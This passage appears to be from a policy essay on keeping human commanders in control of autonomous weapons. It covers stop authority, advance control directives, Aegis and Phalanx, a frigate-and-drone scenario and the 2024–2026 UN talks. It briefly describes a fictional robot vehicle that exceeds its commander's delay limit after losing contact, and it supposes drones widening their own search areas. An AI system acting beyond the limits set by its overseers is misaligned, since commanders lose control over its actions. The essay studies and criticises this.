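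*Battleshort brief discussion* (2020), a personal blog post and so weaker evidence than a Navy manual, describes a similar mode for nuclear propulsion. The commanding officer decides whether to use it, perhaps before entering an area where damage is likely, because waiting until the ship is taking heavy damage may be too late. The crew must then protect the reactor without the automatic safeguards.

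Battle short lets a commander override a shutdown that would otherwise happen. A commander could suspend a technical adviser's stop authority in the same way before a fight but leave her free to warn him, just as the horn still sounds when the interlock is off. The comparison is limited because interlocks mainly protect the ship's own equipment. A captain may sacrifice a computer to save the crew, but that does not give him the same freedom to risk the lives of civilians in a drone's path. He could reasonably suspend a shutdown that protects the drone's motor but keep one that stops the drone when it leaves its permitted area.

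### Conditions for stopping and restarting

A grant of stop authority based on these precedents might read as follows, for one of the armed boats screening the convoy in the earlier example:

> The duty engineer may disarm Boat 3 if it leaves its patrol area or tracks a friendly vessel as hostile. She may not fire its gun, change its targets or re-arm it. She must tell the watch officer at once what she did and why. The captain may suspend this power at any time. Only the captain may order the boat re-armed, after hearing the engineer's advice.

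The engineer can check both triggers from her console and the ship's chart, without judging the wider battle. A broader trigger, such as "if the boat behaves dangerously", would cover more surprises but require tactical judgments she may not be equipped to make. The order lets her disarm the boat but not recall it, so its sonar stays in the screen if a submarine is nearby. The order gives her no power to fire, since knowing the machine does not qualify her to judge a target.

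She also needs some independence from the officer whose success depends on the boat. As at the rocket ranges, she would take information from the boat's crew but report to someone else, perhaps the ship's safety officer.

She has to report immediately because the captain may be relying on a boat that can no longer shoot. A recording would help establish later whether she kept to the triggers. Space Systems Command records the flight control officer's communications from ten minutes before launch until flight control ends.

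Restarting calls for more caution than stopping. If a launch aborts and nobody is sure of the rocket's status, range staff assume it could lift off without warning. They keep the destruct system ready until someone has verified that the rocket is no longer set to launch. After a failed ignition, they generally wait 30 minutes unless they can confirm a misfire sooner. They check that the firing circuit is off and inspect the launch complex before letting people back in. A crew should likewise treat a stopped weapon as dangerous until someone has examined it.

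Operators should repeat the pre-mission checks before restarting the system. Under *14 C.F.R. § 450.159* (2021), commercial launch operators must verify every condition for flight before they launch, and must be able to return the rocket to a safe state after an abort or delay. For Boat 3, the crew would at least confirm its position, software mode and list of friendly vessels before re-enabling its gun.

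The captain may need the boat before the engineer has found the fault. On the Space Force ranges, the commander or a delegate can waive a mandatory launch safety requirement for launches without an FAA licence, but staff must keep a written record. The captain could accept the risk on similar terms. Requiring the engineer's consent to re-arm the boat would turn her power to interrupt the mission into a power to veto it.

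### A firing range is not a battle

Critics can object that range staff face no enemy, can clear the area beforehand and can try again another day, whereas in battle an enemy may benefit from every pause. Space Systems Command makes a similar distinction in its safety manual, which covers work on operational missiles only until they go "on alert". The closest precedent for stop authority therefore ends when a missile is ready for use in war.

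Some safety rules also cover combat. The U.S. Army's *Pamphlet 385-63, Safety* (2014) sets standards for firing weapons safely in training, target practice and, "to the extent practicable, combat". That qualification leaves commanders a great deal of discretion, and the passage does not establish that a soldier may call a cease-fire during a firefight.

Supporters can answer that some wartime conditions resemble those on a test range, as when a boat is returning to port or a drone is crossing friendly territory. But the commander is also easier to reach at those times, so technical staff have less reason to act without asking. The strongest remaining case for the power is an emergency like the one in which the airfield gun fires on a friendly aircraft with no enemy nearby.

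Faults during an attack are a harder case. ICRAC notes that the U.S. Army's Patriot system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. To save them, an adviser with stop authority would have had to recognise the misidentification before the missiles launched and take an air-defence weapon out of action in wartime. Whether that would have saved more lives than it lost depends on what other aircraft or missiles were in the air.

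### Whether a second authority divides command

*Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Cherry, 2020) quotes the American military definition of command and control, which refers to authority exercised by "a properly designated commander". If an engineer disarms a boat that the captain has just ordered into action, the operator has contradictory orders and may lose time working out whom to obey.

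Supporters can reply that the captain, or someone above him, grants the engineer's power and can withdraw it. Her order holds only until the captain gives another, so the operator always knows which order to follow. Captains already delegate a more dangerous power, the authority to release weapons. In *Battle Orders*, a U.S. Navy teaching slide, instructors ask captains how much latitude they plan to give the tactical action officer, the watch officer who fights the ship on the captain's behalf, when granting that authority. Unlike the engineer, that officer belongs to the chain of command and has trained to fight the ship, but the engineer would receive only the power to withhold force.

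This reply weakens one of the original reasons for the power, because a captain who is too eager to finish the mission can suspend the engineer's authority when she is most likely to use it. To prevent that, a superior could grant the authority and reserve the right to withdraw it. In a comparable case, only the Director of the Army Staff or the Commandant of the Marine Corps may modify the two U.S. services' joint range safety regulation during contingency operations. But a captain under attack cannot wait for a decision from Washington, so the superior would probably have to let him suspend the engineer's power first and justify it afterwards.

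Authority over American commercial launches is divided before liftoff. The FAA and the range's safety office jointly review an operator's requests for exemptions from the federal launch rules, and neither may overrule the other's refusal. This works because they have time to argue and a refusal leaves the rocket on the ground. Once a rocket under human control is in flight, one officer decides whether to end the flight. An armed force could do the same by allowing testers and commanders each to refuse to send out a weapon with untested software, while giving the captain the final say once the weapon is under way.

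## The view that the commander decides in advance what may be done at once

A captain can also decide before the ship sails what may be done at once. On this view, a person or machine that later acts within the commander's conditions is carrying out the commander's decision. The commander may authorise a technical adviser to act, but most of the adviser's work comes earlier, while the commander is choosing the conditions.

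### Command at machine speed

An anti-ship missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second. In *Trust in the Machine*, a U.S. Naval War College paper, Montgomery (2019) imagines a salvo of them hitting an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The captain has set the ship's Aegis defence system to wait for an operator's permission, as is usual in peacetime, and the crew has less than five seconds between the alarm and the impact. Nobody can brief a captain in that time, so he has to make any decisions about the attack before the missiles appear.

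Supporters regard a decision made in advance as at least equal to one made in the moment. Navy Warfare Development Command's *Doctrine* (2001) quotes a naval officer named Knox, who wrote in 1915 that doctrine lets subordinate commanders act promptly, and as their chief intends, without first referring each decision upwards. Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that commanders should deliberate ahead of time, with expert help, because training can speed up a practised reaction, to a point, but cannot speed up careful deliberation. A captain who sets the conditions for automatic fire while still in harbour can ask a lawyer about civilian aircraft and an engineer about radar errors, but cannot consult either under attack.

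Approval at the last moment can give a commander less control than it seems to. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano warn that software may narrow a commander's choices by positioning forces and ranking targets before it asks a person to approve a strike. They want developers to build the commander's intent and limits into the software. In their notation, A(f) is the system's behaviour, sorted by how quickly its elements change, and W(f) is a set of weights for the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the conditions. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives S(f), what the system does in practice. The weights preserve slow-changing elements, such as the mission's purpose, and damp or strengthen quick reactions to suit the circumstances. The article reports no test of the model, and a captain would find a curve of weights much harder to check than a written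 rule about when a gun may fire.

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, reaches a similar conclusion by a simpler argument. People design every autonomous weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it, so he considers a human "always in the loop". He thinks that when a staff trained and certified for these weapons has planned a lawful attack, its planning supplies the human judgment that a launch requires. He also warns against keeping launch authority at unnecessarily high levels.

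A commander can therefore decide early, but one who gives a vague order has decided very little. A captain who has authorised "defence of the ship" has not considered whether to fire at a silent drone that might belong to an ally. The more closely the order describes what happens, the more convincing the claim that an automatic action carries out the commander's decision.

### Standing orders and self-defence

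A ship's standing orders are a familiar example. These written instructions stay in force until the captain changes them, and they commonly let the officer on watch turn the ship to avoid a collision while calling the captain. Few people would say that an officer who does this has taken command.

Rules of engagement likewise settle in advance when a unit may use force. Under the American standing rules, a unit's commander keeps the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force, without seeking fresh permission from headquarters. Air-defence units also work under weapons control statuses, which a commander sets in advance. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons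 hold" only in self-defence or on a specific order. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes putting autonomous weapons under these statuses too. A commander who chose "weapons free" would then answer for the results just as they would with a battery that people operate.

A captain cannot hand the self-defence rule to a machine as it stands, because radar can measure a drone's speed and heading but not its owner's intent. Someone has to turn "demonstrated hostile intent" into measurable conditions, such as speed, distance and the lack of a friendly reply, and an innocent aircraft will sometimes meet them. Montgomery thinks misjudgment is especially likely in the "gray zone" between peace and war, where the duty to spare civilians may conflict with the right of self-defence. She believes automation could help crews protect both civilians and themselves, if they can trust it.

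### Aegis and Phalanx

The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as a total weapon system, "from detection to kill". Montgomery explains that before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of likely threats in the area. Operators then write if-then rules, called "doctrine statements", and load them at a console. A simplified rule might have the system engage an air track if it is approaching fast at low altitude and gives no friendly reply. The crew should revise the statements when the ship moves to a new area.

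At sea, the Aegis radar can track more than 100 targets at once. The software checks each target's position, course, speed, category and reply to an electronic identification request against the stored rules. If a target appears hostile, Aegis calculates how to hit it and can then select and launch a weapon without human intervention.

The U.S. Navy deliberately requires a person to act before that last step. Crews write the pause into the doctrine statements, and a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the missile launchers. The captain can therefore let the system detect and classify targets automatically but keep the decision to fire. The switch can prevent a mistaken launch, but it also blocks launches against real attackers. *Weapon Posture 1*, a slide from the Navy's school for surface warfare officers, describes another arrangement, in which the commander may allow automatic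 tracking and engagement but an operator still has to change the system's mode before any weapon can fire.

Montgomery's interviews with Aegis operators suggest two reasons for keeping a person there. The operators believed the commanding officer should make any lethal decision, and they did not trust the system enough just to supervise it. Much of their distrust came from not understanding how the doctrine statements interact. They also knew that turbulent air or a cluttered coastline can make radar show false contacts or miss real ones. The Navy keeps the rate of these errors secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much distrust is justified.

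Montgomery concludes that people are too slow to be the safeguard against machine error, and her missile example supports her claim about their speed. But the interviews also point to a weakness in the case for deciding in advance, because a captain who does not know how twenty rules will combine has not really decided what the ship will do.

The Phalanx gun has a much narrower job. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a U.S. Navy training text, describes it as the final defence against anti-ship missiles and aircraft that get past a ship's other weapons. The gun is largely self-contained, with local and remote control panels, and the crew can choose an automatic or a manual anti-air mode. With automatic mode, the captain mainly decides when to switch it on. Automatic fire is easier to justify here than at long range because the gun can hit only what is already close. Deveraux calls protection against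 incoming missiles a generally accepted necessity, and Directive 3000.09 exempts many supervised defences of this kind from senior review. However, a friendly drone returning to the ship also comes within the gun's range.

### Command by negation

Admirals have used a similar arrangement with human subordinates. Under the Cold War system of composite warfare commanders, the U.S. Navy divided a fleet's missions by environment, such as air, surface and underwater, and delegated defensive and offensive authority to a commander for each. According to CNA, a research organisation that studies naval operations, the Navy wanted a command structure that could react quickly and survive an attack.

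Such delegation often takes the form of command by negation, in which a subordinate acts as planned unless the commander forbids it. An air-defence commander might report that he is about to engage an aircraft to the north, then fire unless the admiral says no.

An operator who supervises an automatic gun is in much the same position as the admiral, because the gun fires unless the operator intervenes. But the air-defence commander's report gives the admiral a moment to object, and the commander may hold fire if the aircraft does something that no rule describes. A gun may give no useful warning, and it will follow its rules whatever the aircraft does.

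Silence is also ambiguous. An admiral who says nothing may agree, but may instead be busy with another attack or have lost radio contact. Command by negation is therefore safest for actions that the superior would accept without hearing of them first. Pausing a weapon when nothing is attacking usually meets that test, as does firing at something that can only be a missile.

### Advance control directives

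Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, models the "advance control directive" on the advance care directives that patients use to record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide. The commander would record what an autonomous system may do while people cannot intervene, either because events move too fast or because the system is out of contact.

The commander would prepare the directive with legal advisers, simulation specialists, decision scientists, technology experts and people with operational experience. The team would rehearse scenarios in simulation at a speed that suits human thought. They would slow the simulation down for a fast system, such as an automatic cyber defence, to examine each choice, and speed it up for a long undersea patrol so that weeks of routine did not dull their attention. They would use what they learned to set the system's options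 and trigger conditions, and the commander would sign the directive.

Devitt suggests nine kinds of content, which individual states would adapt:

- a general description of the system, including its weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions in which it can operate
- the missions authorised, with their parameters
- legal obligations
- the commander's goals, values and tolerance of risk
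- who answers for functions the manufacturer designed and for behaviour the commander authorised
- safety procedures
- how to manage and recover a damaged vehicle
- records for later review

For Devitt, signing makes a commander responsible only if the commander is free to decide, knows the relevant facts and is capable of the task. She compares a commander who receives selective information to a patient whose doctors leave out something important, and doubts that either has made a valid choice. An engineer who hides a known fault from the captain therefore weakens the captain's responsibility as well as the ship's safety. Capability includes reasoning well about probabilities and knowing when the system will halt. Although many specialists contribute, Devitt wants responsibility to rest on an identifiable commander, because other states need to be able to trace a use of force to a person.

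Devitt also reports a serious problem with her model. Researchers have found much evidence that advance care directives do not affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and the choices are rarely simple. She replies that a commander can limit a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement. Her reply addresses the machine's behaviour better than the enemy's, which no directive can limit.

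### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes the term in its title from Devitt but builds on mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them choose how. Devitt's commander approves bounded actions for a range of scenarios. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the commander states the purpose, the acceptable risks and the events the machine must report, and the machine works out the rest. Developers and military users would shape the machine's constraints together, and the unit would train with it before an operation. Accountability would depend on the unit's training, procedures and norms as well as on one person's ability to intervene.

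They illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify him and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The message to the commander doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without hearing from him. He approves the change when he learns of it partway through the journey.

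Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and many commanders would agree, since the soldier reaches surgery. But the commander's limit stopped applying as soon as communications failed, which is when he most needed it. By similar reasoning, an armed drone that could not reach its operator might search beyond its permitted area because finding the target would serve the mission. Commanders should specify in a weapon's orders what it does when it loses contact. For an attack drone, the safest instruction will often be to hold fire and return.

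### What the order should contain

An order approved in advance needs a trigger, a permitted action and a named person or machine to take it. It should also state the area and period in which it applies, whom to tell, how to reverse the action and when the permission lapses.

The trigger is the hardest part to write. Whoever acts must be able to observe it quickly, and it should not depend on the component that may have failed. If a ship's identification software is unreliable, a mismatch with a flight plan on a separate screen is a better trigger than an alarm from that software. The permitted action should be the smallest one likely to prevent the harm, since pausing engagement of one kind of target is less disruptive than a complete shutdown. The commander should name people by their posts and include substitutes, because an engineer may be asleep when the fault appears.

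Whoever acts should announce the action in words that everyone already knows. *Standard Phraseology*, a U.S. Navy training sheet, makes gunnery officers responsible for teaching the proper terms and describes them as especially important when something has gone wrong. The order can include instructions for restarting a stopped weapon, but after mistaken defensive fire a crew can only prevent the next shot.

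The technical adviser contributes most while the commander is drafting the order, by suggesting triggers and testing how the rules combine. The U.S. military specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* supports this work by requiring combat-system manuals to describe capabilities and limitations in manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes. Ships can use that information to write their own doctrine.

During an incident, the adviser checks that the equipment has done what the order assumes and warns the commander if events no longer fit the order. The U.S. Navy (2025) already expects its Aegis technicians to report the system's status and supervise software updates. After the incident, the adviser preserves the records, looks for the cause and recommends whether to renew the order. Deveraux wants formal investigations and perhaps a shared database of mishaps, like those for aviation safety, so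 that commanders can change their orders when a fault is found on another ship.

### A ship, a gun and four friendly drones

Suppose a frigate is escorting merchant ships through a strait while an allied ship flies four surveillance drones nearby. The frigate's automatic gun can fire at missiles and drones. Intelligence officers expect enemy drones to arrive in groups of twenty or more, too many for an operator to approve one by one. With advice from his lawyer and the duty engineer, the captain signs two orders. The stopping order reads:

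> If the defence system marks any track within 500 metres of an allied drone's planned position as hostile, the air-defence operator must at once set the gun to require consent before firing at drones. The duty engineer may order the operator to do this. Neither may change the anti-missile setting. The operator calls "Drone hold" to the captain and the watch officer, who warns the allied ship. Only the captain may restore automatic fire at drones, after hearing the engineer. This order applies in the strait until the escort ends.

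The defensive-fire order reads:

> In the strait, until 18:00, the gun may fire without consent at a track that is flying towards the ship and gives no friendly reply. The track must be either a drone within two kilometres or an object within four kilometres moving faster than 250 metres a second. The operator reports each engagement to the captain as it starts. The captain, watch officer or operator may stop the gun at any time. Permission to fire at drones ends if anyone changes the identification codes or the gun's software. At 18:00 the gun again requires consent for all targets unless the captain renews this order.

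At noon the allied ship changes its drones' identification codes, but the message never reaches the frigate. The permission to fire at drones has therefore lapsed, and nobody on board knows. A few minutes later the first drone flies towards the frigate at 50 metres a second.

| Time | Distance of first drone | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 5 km | The defence system marks the drone as hostile. |
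| 6 seconds | 4.7 km | The operator finds the drone on the flight plan, which is on a separate screen. |
| 8 seconds | 4.6 km | The operator sets the gun to require consent for drones and calls "Drone hold". |
| 15 seconds | 4.25 km | The engineer confirms that the setting has changed and that the anti-missile setting is still automatic. |
| 25 seconds | 3.75 km | The system marks two more drones as hostile. The engineer tells the captain that it is rejecting their replies, but that she does not yet know why. |
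| 30 seconds | 3.5 km | The captain keeps the hold in place. The watch officer asks the allied ship to turn its drones away. |
| 50 seconds | 2.5 km | The first drone turns away. |
| 60 seconds | More than 2 km | On its old course, the drone would now have come within the gun's permitted range. |

The hold took effect without an order from the captain, who could have cancelled it at any point after the operator's call. The engineer did not find the cause within the minute. Her most useful contribution came earlier, when she suggested the flight plan as the trigger, because a trigger based on the identification codes would have failed when the codes did.

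If a missile had appeared at 40 seconds, the gun could still have fired at it, because the stopping order does not change the anti-missile setting. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last four kilometres in about 13 seconds.

The captain would have a harder problem if twenty enemy drones arrived behind the friendly ones. From two kilometres away, they would reach the ship in 40 seconds. If the operator needed five seconds to approve each shot, he could approve only eight in that time. The captain might have to restore automatic fire and accept the risk to the friendly drones. The two orders give him a safe starting position and some time, but he still has to make that decision himself.

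### When events drift from the plan

The main objection to advance approval is that the machine acts in a different situation from the one the commander approved it for. Devitt cites Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian general, who wrote that no plan of operations reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. She also mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

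*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict its behaviour and the ability to correct it. An advance order relies heavily on prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the damage depends on what the weapon can do before someone corrects it. In the worst case, it keeps firing at the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. Software makes the problem worse because every ship with the same faulty rule could make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a human gunner may misread a single situation.

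An enemy can also cause the drift deliberately. If it learns the frigate's stopping order, it can fly its own drones along the allied flight plan, and the operator will hold fire until the crew notices the deception. Secrecy and frequent changes to the flight plan would help, but each change adds a risk that the crew will work from an old copy.

Supporters answer that advance orders should be narrow, should expire and should be reviewed. Scharre gives some support for narrow orders. He accepts that the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable when people use them only in limited, controlled contexts, but doubts that this will hold as the weapons become more complex. A gun that fires only at fast objects within four kilometres is a much better candidate for advance approval than a drone that searches a valley for vehicles. But a narrow order covers fewer unexpected situations.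 If the frigate's gun had mistaken a rescue helicopter for a drone, the operator's authority to stop the gun without asking would have come only from the general clause in the defensive-fire order.

Setting an expiry date on an order deals with changes that nobody notices. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* observes that frequent software updates make it hard for crews to keep their skills current, and that scripted training can hide the decline. An order written for last month's software may therefore be out of date even if the crew still carries it out smoothly. But an order can lapse at the wrong moment, for example while missiles are on their way. A captain can reduce this danger by requiring a warning before the deadline and by naming the setting the weapon returns to. Permission to fire should usually lapse sooner than permission to stop, as it does on the frigate, because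 outdated permission to stop is less likely to kill someone.

Review depends on the commander's attention. A captain who renews twenty orders every morning may stop reading them, and then his signature no longer shows that he has decided anything. Issuing fewer orders would help, as would running exercises with unannounced faults. CNA (2018) recommends combining several practices into a safety net against inadvertent attacks by autonomous weapons. That makes sense here because scope, expiry and review can each fail in a different way.

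The captain also depends on choices that engineers made years earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. If the manufacturer had built the frigate's gun with a single switch for all targets, the captain could not have ordered it to hold fire on drones while still defending against missiles.

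## The view that only limits on the weapon keep humans in command

If engineers settle many of a commander's options before a weapon enters service, it may be too late to protect those options on the day of battle. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that the law should restrict the weapon itself. They want it to limit what the weapon may attack, over what area and for how long, and to forbid its use if nobody can predict what it will strike.

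### The argument from predictability

The law of war requires those planning an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. But News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Without that knowledge, even a careful commander cannot judge whether the harm to civilians would be proportionate.

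An adviser cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. She can warn the commander that the target recogniser may behave oddly in this valley. That is a good reason to keep the drone on the ground, but the warning gives him no control over the drone once he launches it. A stop switch helps only if someone notices the mistake in time and the signal gets through. If the drone hits a vehicle four seconds after selecting it, the operator has only that long to see the choice, recognise that it is wrong and send the command.

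Legal limits can reduce the harm even when nobody knows how often the weapon makes mistakes. Suppose a recogniser mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a rocket launcher. A drone that searches a valley for six hours might pass 3,000 lorries and wrongly select three of them. If the commander confines it to one crossroads for ten minutes, it might pass 20 lorries, and the chance of any mistake falls to about one in 50. If snow made the recogniser much worse and nobody noticed, a drone searching the valley could keep attacking lorries until it ran out of ammunition, while one confined to the crossroads would have only 20 within reach. An officer can also check a crossroads for civilian traffic before the launch, which is hardly possible for a valley.

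Many limits depend on the same software as the weapon, which weakens this argument. Counterfeit satellite signals that send a patrol boat off course will also give a false position to the program that is supposed to keep it inside a boundary. Fuel and ammunition are more dependable limits because a coding error cannot add to them. Limits on the type of target can also fail. A rule confining the Patriot system to missiles and military aircraft would not have saved the three allied airmen the system killed, because they were flying military aircraft.

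### The Red Cross position

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. It would prohibit states from using an autonomous weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, and from developing or using one that targets people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

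The ICRC would allow the remaining weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets because of their use or location, and they can quickly stop being lawful targets. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then carries civilians again. If a commander approved an attack on the bus while it was carrying soldiers, it might no longer be a lawful target an hour later. Approval to attack a tank stays valid longer, so this restriction also makes it safer for a commander to decide in advance.

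The ICRC says the proposed ban on weapons with unpredictable effects puts into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The other two proposals would go beyond existing law, and both were missing from the draft that diplomats were discussing in the summer of 2026. The ICRC still considered that draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### What the expert group agreed

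The diplomats were working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty adopted in 1980 that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties had asked a group of governmental experts to agree on "elements" of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group through 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026.

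The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of December 2025, covers weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. It provides for training the responsible chain of command and for people to understand a weapon's limits. The draft of July 2026 went into more detail about human judgment and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists four components:

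- oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a human can assess whether the use is lawful and ethical
- restrictions on matters such as the type of target, the area, the time and the number of engagements
- assurances that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters
- the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon

Supporters of legal limits therefore want a stop switch too, although they doubt that it is enough. Neither the fourth component nor Directive 3000.09 specifies who may order a stop or whether the operator must ask the commander first.

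The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after several states weakened the text. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records the complaints. Austria said that a few delegations had brought "fundamental changes" at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. France listed several missing elements, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters.

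Limits on changing parameters matter a great deal to a commander who decides in advance, because an order does little to control a machine that can change it. The fictional robot ambulance did something like this when it exceeded its commander's limit on delay. An armed drone that enlarged its own search area would have broken the July rule. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye accepted that rule on the understanding that a weapon could still act by itself within parameters a human had approved, for example to navigate or protect itself.

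Even the word order was contentious. Human Rights Watch had urged the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". After the adoption, the American delegate praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment", a phrase that leaves open what kind of control the group meant. Italy said that people may exercise control directly or indirectly.

The chair did secure a broad definition. He recorded the understanding that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It could therefore cover Anduril's Altius drone, even though its crews operate it as a semi-autonomous weapon. Much as the Pentagon does, he distinguished between a specific group of targets and a whole class of them.

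Sceptics think the group achieved little. According to a post published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the U.S. Military Academy, the final report does little more than restate existing law. But In den Bosch called the result "monumental" and pointed out that states with very different positions had agreed on every paragraph.

### The review conference and the UN votes

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The proposal failed, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. The Convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

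Early on 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

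Estimates of support for a treaty depend on how support is defined. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the Convention, just over half of all its parties. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states pushed for binding rules in November, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

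In the UN General Assembly, a few opponents cannot block a resolution. In November 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). Russia and India voted against it, while China and Israel abstained. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* (Perrin, 2025) reports that the full Assembly adopted another resolution in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The ICRC says that in October 2026, 163 states backed a First Committee resolution calling for states to negotiate an instrument.

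Support has therefore hardly changed, even though the request is now more ambitious than in 2023, when the resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report. But these resolutions are not binding, and several of the states that build the most advanced weapons are outside the majority. The United States and Russia were also among the five states that voted against a broader resolution on military AI in December 2025, which 167 states supported, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

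### The case for existing law and national procedures

Opponents of a treaty also say they want humans in control. Russia told the September meeting that human control helps ensure compliance with the law of war, but that states should choose the "forms and methods" of that control themselves. It saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could make the effects of war less harmful.

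The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) sets out three arguments that the United States relies on. The first is that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters most, in identifying lawful targets, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. The second is that fixed standards would handicap forces whose enemies ignore them. The third is that people already remain accountable for a weapon throughout its life, although in den Bosch told Reuters, in a report carried by Al-Monitor (2026), that other states see gaps in that accountability.

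In March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Like "appropriate" in Directive 3000.09, this wording lets the level of human input vary, so a counter-drone gun under heavy attack may need less of it at the time than a drone hunting targets in a city. India similarly argued in September that states face "different security realities", and asked for a forum to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. Türkiye put on record that the text should not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

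The American point about variety is a good reason not to make an operator approve every shot. It is a weaker objection to the July draft, which relied largely on limits such as area, time and type of target. A frigate's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles within four kilometres could satisfy those limits, and even the ICRC's stricter rule, since missiles are military objectives by nature. The argument about enemies is harder to answer, because a treaty that Russia refused to join would restrain its opponents but not Russia.

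The flexible standard is also weak in practice because "appropriate" judgment can shrink to almost nothing under pressure. The Lieber Institute article cites Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza, and says that operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. But because operators approved the targets, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon as either side uses the term, and legal limits written only for autonomous weapons would not have applied to it. The case is better evidence that human approval can involve little judgment than that a treaty on autonomous weapons would fix the problem.

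### Whether the proposed law requires an adviser

The proposals' requirement for who must be able to understand the weapon has changed several times. In 2021, Brazil, Chile and Mexico wanted to prohibit weapons too complex for a human to understand or explain, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). One engineer who understood the weapon might have satisfied that test, even if she worked far from the commander.

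A later, more demanding draft by the expert group called on states to make a weapon's effects predictable and "explainable to those responsible for their use", which would include the commander. By January 2026 the group had deleted that language, and Human Rights Watch asked for it back in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The July draft again required predictability and explainability, but the ICRC's account of the provision mentions only the weapon's operation and functioning, and doesn't specify to whom these must be explainable. In den Bosch described the final report as requiring that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, but did not say which people.

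None of the provisions that these sources describe requires a state to give the commander access to someone who can explain the weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) quotes the March draft's reference to a "chain of human command and control", but a technical adviser stands outside that chain. The expert group did not create a technical equivalent of the legal advisers that Article 82 requires.

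Supporters of legal limits might reply that a commander should not need a technical adviser. A weapon that he can use safely only with an expert present may be too unpredictable to use at all. But even a simple weapon has operating limits, and somebody must know whether conditions such as snow exceed them. Training would help a commander ask that question, though he might still need someone who has tested the weapon to answer it. On this view, the adviser's most important work comes before the launch, as it does when a commander approves protective actions in advance.

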